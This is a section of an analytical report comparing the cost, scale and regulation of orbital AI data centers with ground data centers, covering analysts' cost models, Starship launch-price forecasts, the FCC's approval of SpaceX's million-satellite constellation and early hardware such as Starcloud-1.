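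Much of the disagreement between the models about today's costs disappears when they all include the cost of the chips. Future costs are harder to agree on because they depend on satellites and rockets that nobody has yet built in quantity.

### How a cost model works

A model adds up the cost of the chips and servers, the facility that powers and cools them, and the daily operation. In orbit, the satellite and its launch take the place of the building. The total then has to be divided by the computing that customers actually get:

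cost per GPU-hour = (yearly payments for chips and facility + yearly operating cost) ÷ (working GPUs × hours in use per year)

The yearly payments depend on the purchase price, how long the equipment lasts, and the cost of capital, which is the return lenders and investors demand.

In *To Boldly Go*, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) compared the cost of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, drawing 30.5 kilowatts in total, in orbit and on the ground in 2026. They worked through this example for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells access to the full model.

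| | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers, purchase price | $0.98 million | $0.99 million |
| Satellite and launch, or building | $3.1 million | $0.38 million |
| Chips and servers, per GPU-hour | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| Satellite and launch, or building, per GPU-hour | $6.29 | $0.36 |
| Operation, per GPU-hour | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Total per GPU-hour | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Total after spares and downtime | $10.91 | $2.49 |

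Launch accounts for $1.6 million of the $3.1 million. The satellite costs about 8 times as much as its share of a building, but 17 times as much per hour of use. The hourly ratio is higher because Nishball and colleagues assume that a satellite lasts 5 years and a building 15, and that investors want a return of 15% a year from a project in orbit but 10.3% from one on the ground. If the satellite lasted 10 years and the other assumptions stayed the same, its hourly cost would fall from $6.29 to about $4.27.

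The last row accounts for the share of time in use. The GPUs in orbit lose 5% of their hours to radiation faults, and the operator launches 20% more of them than it needs because nobody can replace the ones that break:

$8.64 × 1.20 ÷ 0.95 = $10.91

Operating costs on the ground, mostly electricity, are only 21 cents per GPU-hour. Operating costs in orbit are higher at first, because the cost of a whole ground control system is spread across only a few satellites.

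### Deutsche Bank's figures with and without chips

Deutsche Bank's Edison Yu and colleagues published a model of SpaceX's plans on July 14, 2026, a month after the company went public. Long Yue (2026) summarized it in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, in an article whose title translates as *Closing In Within 5 Years, Ahead of the Ground Within 10*. The bank's ratios compare only non-compute costs. The last row of the table adds the bank's estimate of $21 billion of chips per gigawatt to both the orbital and ground costs.

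| For one gigawatt | Existing rockets and satellites (2027) | SpaceX's AI1 satellite (2029) | AI2 satellite (2032) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch cost per kilogram | $1,429 | $398 | $170 |
| Non-compute cost in orbit | $115 billion | $27 billion | $15 billion |
| Non-compute cost on the ground | $20 billion | $23 billion | $25 billion |
| Ratio without chips | About 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Ratio with chips | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

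For the first column:

($115 billion + $21 billion) ÷ ($20 billion + $21 billion) = 3.3

The ratio without chips shows how far satellites and rockets have to improve. Customers also have to buy the chips, so the ratio with chips is the better guide to what computing would cost. Including chips makes orbit look less expensive relative to the ground now, but it also reduces the projected saving in 2032 from 40% to 22%.

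The bank's forecast depends as much on changes to the satellite as on changes to the rocket. The bank puts non-compute satellite hardware at $50,000 per kilowatt in 2027, or $50 billion of the $115 billion. The other $65 billion is for launch, which at $1,429 per kilogram implies about 45 kilograms per kilowatt, well within the range that Turyshev calculated in April. For 2029, the bank assumes about 14 kilograms and $13,000 per kilowatt. It expects cheaper satellites partly because it thinks mass production could cut the price of radiators from $8,000 to $1,000 per square meter. AI1 has 110 square meters of radiator and runs at about 120 kilowatts, so the lower radiator price would save roughly $6,400 per kilowatt.

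Deutsche Bank had predicted in January that costs in orbit would converge with those on the ground within the next decade, according to Deep News' *Not Science Fiction!*, though the article's headline said they would match "by 2030". In the July model, orbit is still slightly more expensive in 2029.

### Putting the other estimates on the same basis

Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) gives $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, before chips. One dollar per watt is the same as $1 billion per gigawatt, so these figures can go straight into the same calculation:

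($75 + $21) ÷ ($17 + $21) = 2.5

| Model | Published ratio for today | Chips included? | Ratio with chips | Launch cost today, per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | About 6 | No | 3.3 | $1,429 |
| Futurum | About 4.5 | No | 2.5 | $1,400 |
| Nishball and colleagues | 3.6 per GPU-hour | Yes | 3.6 | $1,400–1,800 |
| BCG | 2.5–3 | Yes | 2.5–3 | $1,500 |
| Bain | 1.5 | Probably | 1.5 | $600 |

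With chips included, four of the five models put today's cost in orbit at 2.5 to 3.6 times the cost on the ground. These ratios are much closer together than the published ones, although the models are not fully independent because the analysts start from similar launch prices.

*Space-Based Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group article by Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026), estimates the cost of one megawatt of capacity over 20 years of ownership, including chips. The estimate is $660 million to $750 million in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. GPUs make up about half of the orbital cost, or $330 million to $375 million.

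That is more than the entire cost of the ground data center. BCG must therefore be assuming that the orbital operator buys more GPUs or more expensive ones, whereas the calculation for Deutsche Bank uses the same chip cost for both sides. Satellite failures are a likely reason. BCG notes that a fault may force an operator to retire a whole satellite, and it appears to start from a failure rate of 30%. The two results are close when chips are included, but this is partly a coincidence.

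Chips' large share of the cost also explains why Elbert and colleagues expect the ground to stay cheaper. Launch is only about a fifth of their orbital cost, so even with free launches, orbit would be about 2.1 times as expensive as the ground, using the midpoints of their ranges. In their realistic case for the next five to ten years, launch costs fall by 67%, to about $500 per kilogram, and satellites weigh half as much. Orbit then costs 1.8 times as much as the ground if the failure rate stays at 30%, and 1.5 times if it falls to 10%. In their most favorable case, with a fully successful Starship and a 5% failure rate, orbit still costs 1.1 times as much.

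BCG nevertheless expects satellites to win 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040. It thinks some customers will pay extra, such as governments that must keep sensitive data off foreign networks.

Bain, another consultancy, is the outlier. It estimates that 100 megawatts in orbit would cost about 50% more per kilowatt than on the ground. Its launch cost of $600 per kilogram for SpaceX's Falcon 9 is less than half of what the other models use, and is probably closer to what a launch costs SpaceX than to what a customer pays. Bain says a gigawatt would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches of 23 tons each, or 23 kilograms per kilowatt. Raising the launch cost to Deutsche Bank's $1,429 would add:

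($1,429 − $600) × 23 = about $19,000 per kilowatt

Deutsche Bank estimates that a ground data center costs $42,500 per kilowatt over five years, including chips. If Bain's ground cost is similar and its 50% premium for orbit also includes chips, the higher launch cost would raise Bain's ratio of orbital to ground cost from 1.5 to almost 2.

Most of these firms have a business interest in the subject. BCG and Bain advise companies that might invest in orbit. Futurum discloses that it works for many technology companies, including some it discusses in the article. SemiAnalysis sells its model, and investment banks earn fees from companies like the ones their analysts cover. All of them benefit from interest in orbital data centers, whatever the results of their models. They would have more reason to call the subject important than to call orbit cheap today, and none of them says it is cheap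 today.

### Forecasts of launch cost and parity

Almost every forecast of cost parity depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket. It has a booster, which returns to the launch site, and an upper stage called the Ship, which goes on to orbit. Reusing both would spread the cost of building them over many flights.

Parrack and Moorhouse, writing for the research organization Forethought, used a simple calculation. They assumed that a booster costs $60 million and a Ship $30 million, and that each flight costs $5 million to operate. If each part flies ten times and the rocket carries 150 tons:

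($6 million + $3 million + $5 million) ÷ 150,000 kg = $93 per kilogram

Falcon 9 boosters typically fly about 15 times, and one has flown 33 times, so ten flights is a modest target for Starship's booster. Reusing the Ship is harder because it returns from orbit at much higher speed and needs a heat shield that survives without expensive repairs. When Parrack and Moorhouse wrote in May 2026, SpaceX had reflown a Starship booster but had never caught a Ship or flown one twice.

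| How much of Starship SpaceX reuses | Parrack and Moorhouse, per kg | Deutsche Bank, per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $475 | $4,933 |
| Part of it | $228 | $398 |
| All of it | $93 | $170 |
| All of it, many times and quickly | $19–51 | $32 |

The two estimates of launch cost are fairly close for a mature Starship but differ tenfold for one that flies only once. The difference probably comes from assumptions about what the early rockets cost to build or how much they can carry. It matters to operators who want to launch before SpaceX has mastered reuse, because they would pay the early price.

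Parrack and Moorhouse also calculated what a launch would cost SpaceX, but SpaceX could charge its customers much more. As long as it has no serious competitor, a startup such as Starcloud might see little of the saving from lower launch costs, while SpaceX's own data centers would get the full benefit.

Analysts disagree about how far the launch cost has to fall:

| Source | Launch cost | Expected result |
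|---|---|---|
| SatNews (2026), reporting a BNP Paribas note | Below about $300 | Orbit becomes viable, no date |
| Altman Solon's *Data Centers in Space* (2026) | $200 or less | Broad competition with the ground after 2035 |
| Deutsche Bank | $398, then $170 | Parity between 2029 and 2032 |
| Parrack and Moorhouse | About $100 | Parity in 3 to 5 years from 2026 |
| Bain | $50–100 | Economics could favor orbit by the mid-2030s |
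| Nishball and colleagues | Falling toward $250 | Parity in about 2040 |
| Elbert and colleagues | Falling to about $500 | No parity, 1.5 times the ground's cost |

Bain expects orbital data centers to begin scaling in the early 2030s, a few years before it thinks the economics could favor them. News outlets covered the BNP Paribas note, by the analyst Nick Jones, on March 15, the day before Nvidia announced the Space-1 module. So sell-side analysts were studying orbital data centers that week, even though the published notes on Nvidia's conference did not mention them.

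Altman Solon, a consultancy that advises data center investors, supports its $200/kg threshold by saying that Google independently found parity at the same price. Google's claim was narrower. As *The $200/kg Threshold* explains, Google compared the yearly cost of launching a satellite, not including the satellite itself, with the yearly electricity bill of a data center on Earth, and said this was not a complete cost comparison.

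### Satellite cost, lifetime and failures

Forethought's model is the most favorable to orbit. Parrack and Moorhouse calculated the cost of one gigawatt over five years, with $25.6 billion of chips in every case.

| Scenario | Total | Without chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar power and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
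| Ground, off-grid with large batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg, hardware 17% lighter | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg, hardware 54% lighter | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

At $100 per kilogram, orbit is 7% cheaper than a data center on the grid. But the $9.4 billion for everything except chips also includes a 38% surcharge for failures, so the satellites and their launch cost only about $6.8 billion before it. Deutsche Bank expects satellite hardware alone to cost $13 billion per gigawatt in 2029. Using that figure in the Forethought model, with the surcharge and with free launches, gives:

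$25.6 billion + ($13 billion × 1.38) = $43.5 billion

Data centers in orbit would then cost 16% more than those on the ground even if launches were free. Forethought's result therefore depends as much on cheap satellites as on cheap launches, although Parrack and Moorhouse present launch cost as the deciding factor.

The surcharge is based on a failure rate of 9% a year, taken from a large cluster of GPUs that Meta runs on the ground. At that rate, 38% of the chips would be dead after five years without repairs. The model raises the cost of satellites and launch by the same percentage, because a dead chip wastes the solar panels and radiators that served it. It leaves out replacement chips, since an operator on the ground would have to buy them too.

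That reasoning works only if chips fail equally often in both places. If 18% of the working chips in orbit failed each year, 63% would be dead after five years. The surcharge would rise to 63%, adding about $1.7 billion to the $100-per-kilogram scenario. The operator would also have to buy about $6.5 billion more in chips than a ground operator. The total would be $43 billion, about 15% more than on the ground. Parrack and Moorhouse acknowledge that nobody knows the true failure rate in orbit and that it could be much higher than they estimate.

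Deutsche Bank's forecast for 2032 is more sensitive to how long a ground data center lasts. The bank sets the full price of the ground facility against a satellite, although SpaceX's current satellites last about five years and the power equipment and buildings on the ground can serve several generations of chips. If the ground facility lasts 15 years, only a third of its price belongs to a five-year comparison. Assuming that $4.5 billion of the bank's $25 billion is five years of operating costs, as in its present-day figures, the ground cost becomes:

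$4.5 billion + ($20.5 billion ÷ 3) = $11.3 billion

| Change to Deutsche Bank's 2032 case | Ratio without chips | Ratio with chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| SpaceX reuses only part of Starship ($398 per kg) | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Launch cost stays at $1,429 per kg | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| The ground facility lasts 15 years | 1.33 | 1.11 |

A delay in reusing the Ship barely changes the result, because Deutsche Bank expects satellites to weigh only about 11 kilograms per kilowatt by then. Giving the ground facility a longer life moves parity beyond 2032. Parrack and Moorhouse already make this correction by spreading the cost of ground construction over 20 years, which is one reason their ground cost is so much lower than the bank's. The correction may understate ground costs if buildings from 2032 need expensive changes to power or cool the chips of 2042.

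Futurum's Brendan Burke also thinks cheap launches will not be enough. Burke says three things have to improve together. The launch cost per kilogram has to fall from $1,400 to $200, satellite hardware has to halve in price to $11 per watt, and each kilogram of satellite has to supply 80 watts instead of 40. If those figures describe the whole satellite, the future cost per watt would be:

$11 + ($200 ÷ 80) = $13.50

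After all three improvements, orbit would cost $13.50 per watt, less than the $17 on the ground. But the same formula gives $57 for today, $18 less than the $75 that Burke quotes. Either today's satellites are heavier than the inputs imply, or the $75 includes other costs. If those other costs remained, orbit would still cost $31.50 per watt after the improvements.

### The cost of keeping the chips up to date

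A satellite operator could send robots to replace old GPUs. Turyshev modeled such a system in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* and found that each megawatt would need 393 to 419 robotic operations a year. About 70 would deal with broken or worn-out parts, and the rest would be planned upgrades.

Repair and upgrades in orbit would become affordable only after launch prices fall, because they would take about 6.6 tons of cargo per megawatt each year. Launching five years' worth of that cargo would cost $47 million at $1,429 per kilogram, which is more than Deutsche Bank's figure for the full cost of a megawatt on the ground, including chips. At $100 per kilogram, it would cost $3.3 million.

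Turyshev compared prices directly in a later paper, which Tomaswick (2026) covered on November 29 in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* Turyshev assumes that operators replace the computers every four years. Replacing only the computers, rather than the whole spacecraft, cuts the cargo by 43% but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because the new processors and memory are so expensive. If operators replace only the processors, the older parts cannot move data fast enough for the new chips, so output is 17% lower than when they replace the entire computers, and each calculation costs 15% more.

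Turyshev found that even with launches at $100 per kilogram, orbit would cost 19% to 29% more than the ground at current electricity prices. The two would cost the same only if electricity cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the industrial price in Texas. A rough check supports this, since going from 8 to 25 cents adds about $7,400 per kilowatt over five years, or 18% of Deutsche Bank's $42,500.

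Parrack and Moorhouse found orbit 7% cheaper at the same launch price. Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from the satellites. Turyshev's maintenance study puts them at 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt with robots and spares, so launching them at $100 per kilogram would cost $5,000 to $7,500 per kilowatt. In Forethought's model, the launch, the satellite and the failure surcharge together cost $9,400 per kilowatt.

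### What a gigawatt costs on the ground

The cost of building on the ground is also uncertain. Deutsche Bank puts the capital cost of one gigawatt at $38 billion, including $21 billion for chips. Nishball and colleagues' example works out to about $45 billion, including $32 billion for chips and servers. Van Berkel gives a range of $35 billion to $60 billion and attributes more of the cost to the site, including $14 billion to $18 billion for electrical equipment. Van Berkel and Deutsche Bank both drew on the research group Epoch AI, so their similar totals are not independent.

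According to Long Yue, Huang gave a much higher figure at an Nvidia event in Taipei, saying that a new one-gigawatt "AI factory" could cost close to $100 billion, about half of it for computing. That would leave about $50 billion for everything else, four times as much as in Nishball and colleagues' example. Deutsche Bank's $27 billion figure for satellites in 2029 is roughly half of that $50 billion but more than twice Nishball and colleagues' figure. Huang sells equipment for these sites, and he was describing the newest and most complex ones.

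Burke used Huang's figure of $100 per watt on the ground to argue that ground costs are rising toward those in orbit, saying that $75 per watt in orbit "does start to actually line up" with it. But the $75 excludes chips, and half of the $100 is for computing. Without that half, the ground costs $50 per watt, so orbit would still cost 1.5 times as much before chips.

Burke's broader point, that building on the ground is getting more expensive, has better support. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a site with a grid connection costs $12 million to $15 million per megawatt before chips, and that one generating its own power costs $15 million to $20 million. They expect the cost to pass $20 million once builders also have to pay for new factories to make transformers and turbines. That would still be far below the $100 million per megawatt that their satellite costs today.

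In the model's base case, construction on the ground keeps growing, and orbit still costs about 30% more in the early 2030s and reaches parity in about 2040. In an alternative "Elon Musk" case, the capacity that builders add on the ground each year peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades. Orbit comes close to parity by the early 2030s, partly because building on the ground has become so difficult and expensive.

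## How construction on the ground compares in size, speed and permission

Forecasts that favor orbit often assume that construction on the ground will soon slow. In Nishball and colleagues' "Elon Musk" case, for example, it peaks in 2028. The largest companies' plans for 2026, as reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), showed no sign of a slowdown.

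| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| Total | Up to about $740 billion |

At Deutsche Bank's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, chips included, $740 billion would pay for about 19 gigawatts. The companies will build less than that, because the money also covers Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. Half the money would still pay for nearly ten gigawatts in one year.

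### Matching one site in orbit

The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) estimated that 946 megawatts of power were available to the site's computers. SpaceX, which has the biggest plans for data centers in orbit, owns Colossus 2 through xAI.

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, toward the lower end of Turyshev's range, satellites with the same computing power would weigh:

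946,000 kW × 40 kg/kW = 37.8 million kg, or about 38,000 metric tons

A rocket that carries 100 tons would need about 380 launches to lift them. Only Starship is meant to carry that much, and SpaceX was still test-flying it in mid-November, according to a photo caption in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026).

The world launches far less than 38,000 tons a year. SpaceX flew about 14 Falcon 9s a month in 2025. If each had carried 23 tons, the load Bain assumes, they would have lifted about 3,900 tons that year. SpaceX accounts for at least four-fifths of the mass that reaches orbit, so the world total was at most about 5,000 tons. The true figure is lower because a Falcon 9 carries less than 23 tons when SpaceX recovers the booster.

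| Mass per kilowatt | Mass to match Colossus 2 | 100-ton launches | Years of current world launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | 9,500 tons | 95 | 1.9 |
| 20 kg (Starlink V3) | 19,000 tons | 190 | 3.8 |
| 40 kg | 38,000 tons | 380 | 7.6 |

Even at Musk's figure, it would take all the world's rockets almost two years to match one site on the ground, if they carried nothing else.

### How quickly each can grow

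Getting electricity causes some of the longest delays on the ground. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that large new data centers in Northern Virginia could wait up to seven years for a connection from Dominion Energy, the local utility. A developer that wants to generate its own power may also have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or four years of output at the rate it planned to reach in 2026.

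Developers have found faster ways to get power. Smaller turbines and engines are easier to get than the large ones utilities buy. xAI used mobile gas turbines in Memphis. Fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it, are another option. Bloom Energy said in July 2025 that it expected to supply, within 90 days, enough fuel cells to run an entire Oracle data center.

Construction can be very quick once there is power. xAI and Nvidia built the first Colossus in 122 days, inside a former appliance factory. xAI bought the main site for Colossus 2 in March 2025, about 18 months before Epoch AI's estimate of 946 megawatts. These projects are unusually fast, and xAI was willing to pay for speed, but a company that wants to put AI computers in orbit would presumably be just as willing.

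Putting the same capacity into orbit in 18 months would take about 7,900 satellites of 120 kilowatts each, the power of SpaceX's AI1 design, and about 21 Starship flights a month. SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025, so it would have to build satellites faster than it does now, but less than twice as fast. Each one would weigh 4.8 tons, several times as much as a current Starlink, so launch capacity would limit the project more than satellite production would.

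Data center capacity in orbit could grow faster later if SpaceX gets Starship flying daily. A factory can turn out identical satellites, and none of them needs a new grid connection or building, so SpaceX could add capacity without repeating the work that each new site on Earth requires.

### Permission on the ground

Data centers usually need approval from local officials, and residents have become better at stopping them. They object to noise, water use, higher electricity bills and pollution from on-site generators, including xAI's turbines in Memphis. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that local groups blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In October 2026, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, faced a proposed moratorium on new ones.

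Most of the $64 billion was for delayed projects, and a developer blocked in one county or state can try another. Local opposition therefore raises costs and causes delays, but it would limit the total that companies can build only if it spread across many states or succeeded in Congress.

### The FCC's authorization

Satellite operators need approval from national regulators. In the United States, this is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites and their use of radio frequencies. SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026 to operate up to one million computing satellites, and the FCC (2026) accepted the application for review on February 4. It granted the authorization on November 25, less than ten months after SpaceX applied. The full set of satellites would supply 120 gigawatts, equal to 127 sites the size of Colossus 2. No builder on the ground could get approval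 for that much computing from a single agency.

CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the main conditions of the approval. The satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind, may orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers. They must communicate mainly by laser and may use their assigned radio frequencies only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX would therefore have to send customers' data by laser or relay it through other satellites with their own radio links. SpaceX must also stop any transmission that causes harmful interference and cannot demand protection from interference from others.

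SpaceX also has to meet four deadlines. The last column of the table shows the average number of satellites it would have to add each year between one deadline and the next.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

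SpaceX had more than 11,000 satellites in orbit in November, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), seven and a half years after its first large Starlink launch. To meet the last deadline after meeting the one before it, SpaceX would have to launch that many satellites about every 16 days. At 4.8 tons per satellite, this would take about 12,000 Starship flights a year, or 33 a day. Musk's lighter satellites would reduce that to about eight flights a day.

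Newsweek wrote that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites, while CircleID and Neenan both give 2040 as the deadline for launching them. These accounts may be compatible, because an operator that misses an FCC deadline normally keeps the satellites it has launched and loses the right to launch the rest.

The early deadlines are generous. SpaceX can meet the first, in November 2033, with a single satellite, and it has 12 years to launch half the constellation. Amazon's 2020 license for its satellite internet network allowed six years to launch half of the satellites. The FCC's decision therefore removes a legal obstacle for SpaceX but is little evidence of when, or whether, the satellites will launch.

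SpaceX needs separate approval for its launches. Federal environmental reviews in 2025 and early 2026 considered up to 25 Starship flights a year from Texas and 120 from two pads in Florida. At 145 flights a year, SpaceX would need more than two and a half years to match Colossus 2. It can apply for more flights, but people living near launch sites can object to noise and closures, much as people near data centers do.

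### Objections from Amazon and astronomers

Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite internet business, petitioned the FCC in March to deny SpaceX's application. It argued that deployment would take "centuries" even with all the world's launch capacity, as Forrester (2026) reported in *Amazon Leo urges FCC to block Musk’s 1m satellite plan*. That is correct at current launch rates. At Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a million satellites would weigh 1.2 million tons and take 240 years to launch. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, they would take 960 years. But SpaceX's plan depends on Starship raising launch rates enormously, and the calculation shows how large the increase must be without ruling it out.

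Amazon's other complaint was that SpaceX might be trying to claim a large share of low Earth orbit with "no genuine intent to deploy," according to Via Satellite (2026). Other operators would then have to plan around satellites that might never launch. The FCC's conditions only partly address this. SpaceX gets no protection from radio interference, but the first deadline that requires a large number of satellites is not until 2035.

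Amazon has an interest in the outcome because it competes with SpaceX in satellite internet and runs a large cloud business on the ground. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, responded that Amazon should focus on its own missed targets, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). In March Amazon had 212 satellites in orbit and needed 1,616 by July 30. Carr's reply didn't address whether SpaceX's plan was realistic. If anything, Amazon's delay is a reason to doubt that plan, because one of the world's richest companies had reached only 13% of a far smaller target.

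SpaceX answered the objections in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) on March 16, the day Nvidia announced the Space-1 module. A week later, the American Astronomical Society (2026) replied that the satellites would significantly harm federally funded astronomy. Britain's Royal Astronomical Society expected the satellites to add thousands of objects visible to the naked eye, according to Astronomy's *New satellite constellations could ruin the night sky, astronomers warn*.

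Telescopes are more sensitive than eyes, and a satellite crossing the field of view leaves a bright streak in the image. SpaceX has made newer Starlinks dimmer by using less reflective materials and tilting their solar panels away from Earth. In *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, the astronomer John Barentine said the new plan would undermine that progress. A computing satellite's large panels and radiators would make it harder to keep dim. *Crowded Orbits, Fading Skies* (2026), a paper from Cambridge Judge Business School, counted more than 1.7 million satellites in current FCC proposals, over half of them SpaceX's.

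Astronomers may have had little chance of winning on this point at the FCC. In July the agency approved a satellite designed to reflect sunlight onto the Earth and said it had no authority over the effects of satellites' light (Zhang, 2026, *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers*). Environmental and scientific groups have asked the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it reviews their combined environmental effects (Earthjustice, *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*).

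Debris is a problem for other satellite operators too. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, told Newsweek that even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit. If 1% of a million satellites failed and SpaceX could not steer them down, 10,000 would be left in orbit, nearly as many as SpaceX has now. Radisic also argued that one country's licensing process should not settle a matter that affects every country with satellites in low orbit.

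The FCC postponed its decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites in ways other than letting them burn up in the atmosphere. SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites it has launched and how many it has removed from service.

### Repairs and upgrades

On the ground, a technician can swap a faulty server for a spare and often have the rack working again the same day. At about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, the figure in Nishball and colleagues' example, Colossus 2 would have enough power for roughly 500,000 GPUs. If 9% failed each year, the rate that Parrack and Moorhouse took from Meta's cluster, technicians would replace about 120 a day.

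A constellation that matches Colossus 2 would need about 3,400 tons of new satellites each year, or 34 Starship flights, to replace 9% of its capacity.

Replacing old satellites adds a larger burden. If satellites last five years, the operator has to replace a fifth of them every year to keep the constellation the same size. That means launching about 7,600 tons a year, one and a half times what the whole world launches now. Owners of data centers on the ground also replace their chips every few years, but they can keep the building.

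An operator that continuously replaced its satellites would always have some of the latest chips in orbit, and could improve the panels and radiators at the same time. But if each satellite lasted five years, maintaining SpaceX's full million would mean launching and disposing of about 550 every day.

### Work that has to be done in space

Ground capacity is a poor substitute when the data originates in space. Suppose a satellite's sensors collect 10 gigabits per second all the time, its link can send 1 gigabit per second, and it passes over a ground station for ten minutes of each 95-minute orbit. It can send down:

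(1 × 10) ÷ (10 × 95) = about 1% of its data

More ground stations or relay satellites would help bring down the other 99% of the data, so some operators may find it cheaper to buy better communications than to put a large computer on board. Building more data centers on Earth would not help, because that data never reaches them. An on-board computer is most useful when operators need an answer urgently.

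Distance can also make ground computing useless. A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so a spacecraft landing on Mars has to process its own images. Satellites that route traffic for other satellites, as Kepler's do, have a similar reason to compute on board. Governments that want to keep data off foreign networks have a weaker reason to use orbit, because most can build a data center at home.

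These uses need much less power than AI does on Earth. A Jetson Orin module draws up to 60 watts. If each of SpaceX's 11,000 satellites carried four modules, as Kepler's do, the modules would draw a total of about 2.6 megawatts, or 0.3% of the power available to the computers at Colossus 2.

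## Hardware flown, money raised and contracts signed

By December 2026, companies had flown only a few kilowatts of Nvidia computers in orbit, mostly for edge computing. Investors had funded much larger plans, and Nvidia had designed a system for one of them.

### Computers already in orbit

In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, which carries one H100. Starcloud used the chip to train a small language model with NanoGPT, a compact program that many people use to learn how such models work. SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026) called this the first AI training run in orbit. The training text, Shakespeare's works, came from Earth, so the run was a very small example of data center work.

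Nvidia rates the most powerful version of the H100 at 700 watts. The training run showed that an ordinary data center GPU can survive a launch and do useful calculations in space. It did not show how thousands of GPUs would exchange data in orbit or what the computing would cost.

Kepler Communications has more computers in orbit, but each is much smaller. Kepler announced in *Kepler Deploys First Space-Based, Scalable Cloud Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA* (2026) that the computers on its relay satellites were in service. Its 40 Jetson Orin modules draw at most 2.4 kilowatts in total. Kepler also routes data, sells processing and carries other companies' equipment on the satellites. Axiom Space, which is developing commercial space stations, put two computing nodes on them in January 2026, though it is unclear how much work the nodes do.

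| Computer | Nvidia hardware | Maximum power of that hardware | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | One H100 | 0.7 kW | Earth, for the training run |
| Kepler's ten satellites | 40 Jetson Orin modules | 2.4 kW | Mostly other satellites |
| Planet Labs' Pelican-4 | One Jetson Orin module | 0.06 kW | The satellite's own camera |

Together these computers can draw about 3.2 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Colossus 2 has about 300,000 times as much power for its computers.

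Starcloud planned to launch a larger satellite, Starcloud-2, later in 2026. The American Bazaar reported that it would carry several GPUs (including one from Nvidia's Blackwell generation), a server from Amazon's cloud business and a bitcoin-mining computer. Bitcoin mining suits a satellite because it needs a lot of computation but very little data.

Starcloud-3 would be a 200-kilowatt spacecraft weighing three tons, according to Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation* (2026). That is 15 kilograms per kilowatt, less than half the lowest figure in Turyshev's one-megawatt design. Starcloud designed it to launch on SpaceX's Starship, so it cannot fly until that rocket is ready. Starcloud eventually hopes to launch 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing, or about 227 kilowatts each.

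### Starcloud's funding

Different news reports say Starcloud raised $170 million, $200 million, $250 million or $450 million. All four figures are correct because two are for single rounds and two are running totals.

| Period | Raised | Total so far | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | About $30 million | About $30 million | |
| March 2026 | $170 million | $200 million | $1.1 billion |
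| August 2026 | $250 million | $450 million | $2.3 billion |

Starcloud's March funding round is weak evidence of a reaction to Nvidia's plan. The company announced the round on March 30, two weeks after Nvidia's conference, but had raised the money in two stages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Space data center startup Starcloud raises $170M at $1.1B valuation* (2026). Investors usually take more than two weeks to agree on a deal of that size, so they had probably made most of their decisions before Huang's speech.

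Starcloud's August round came late enough that it could reflect investors' reaction to Nvidia's plan, and Nvidia took part. In its release, which StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation* (2026) reproduced in edited form, Starcloud said it was working with Nvidia on the Space-1 module. The $2.3 billion valuation includes the new $250 million, so investors valued the existing company at $2.05 billion, 86% more than in March.

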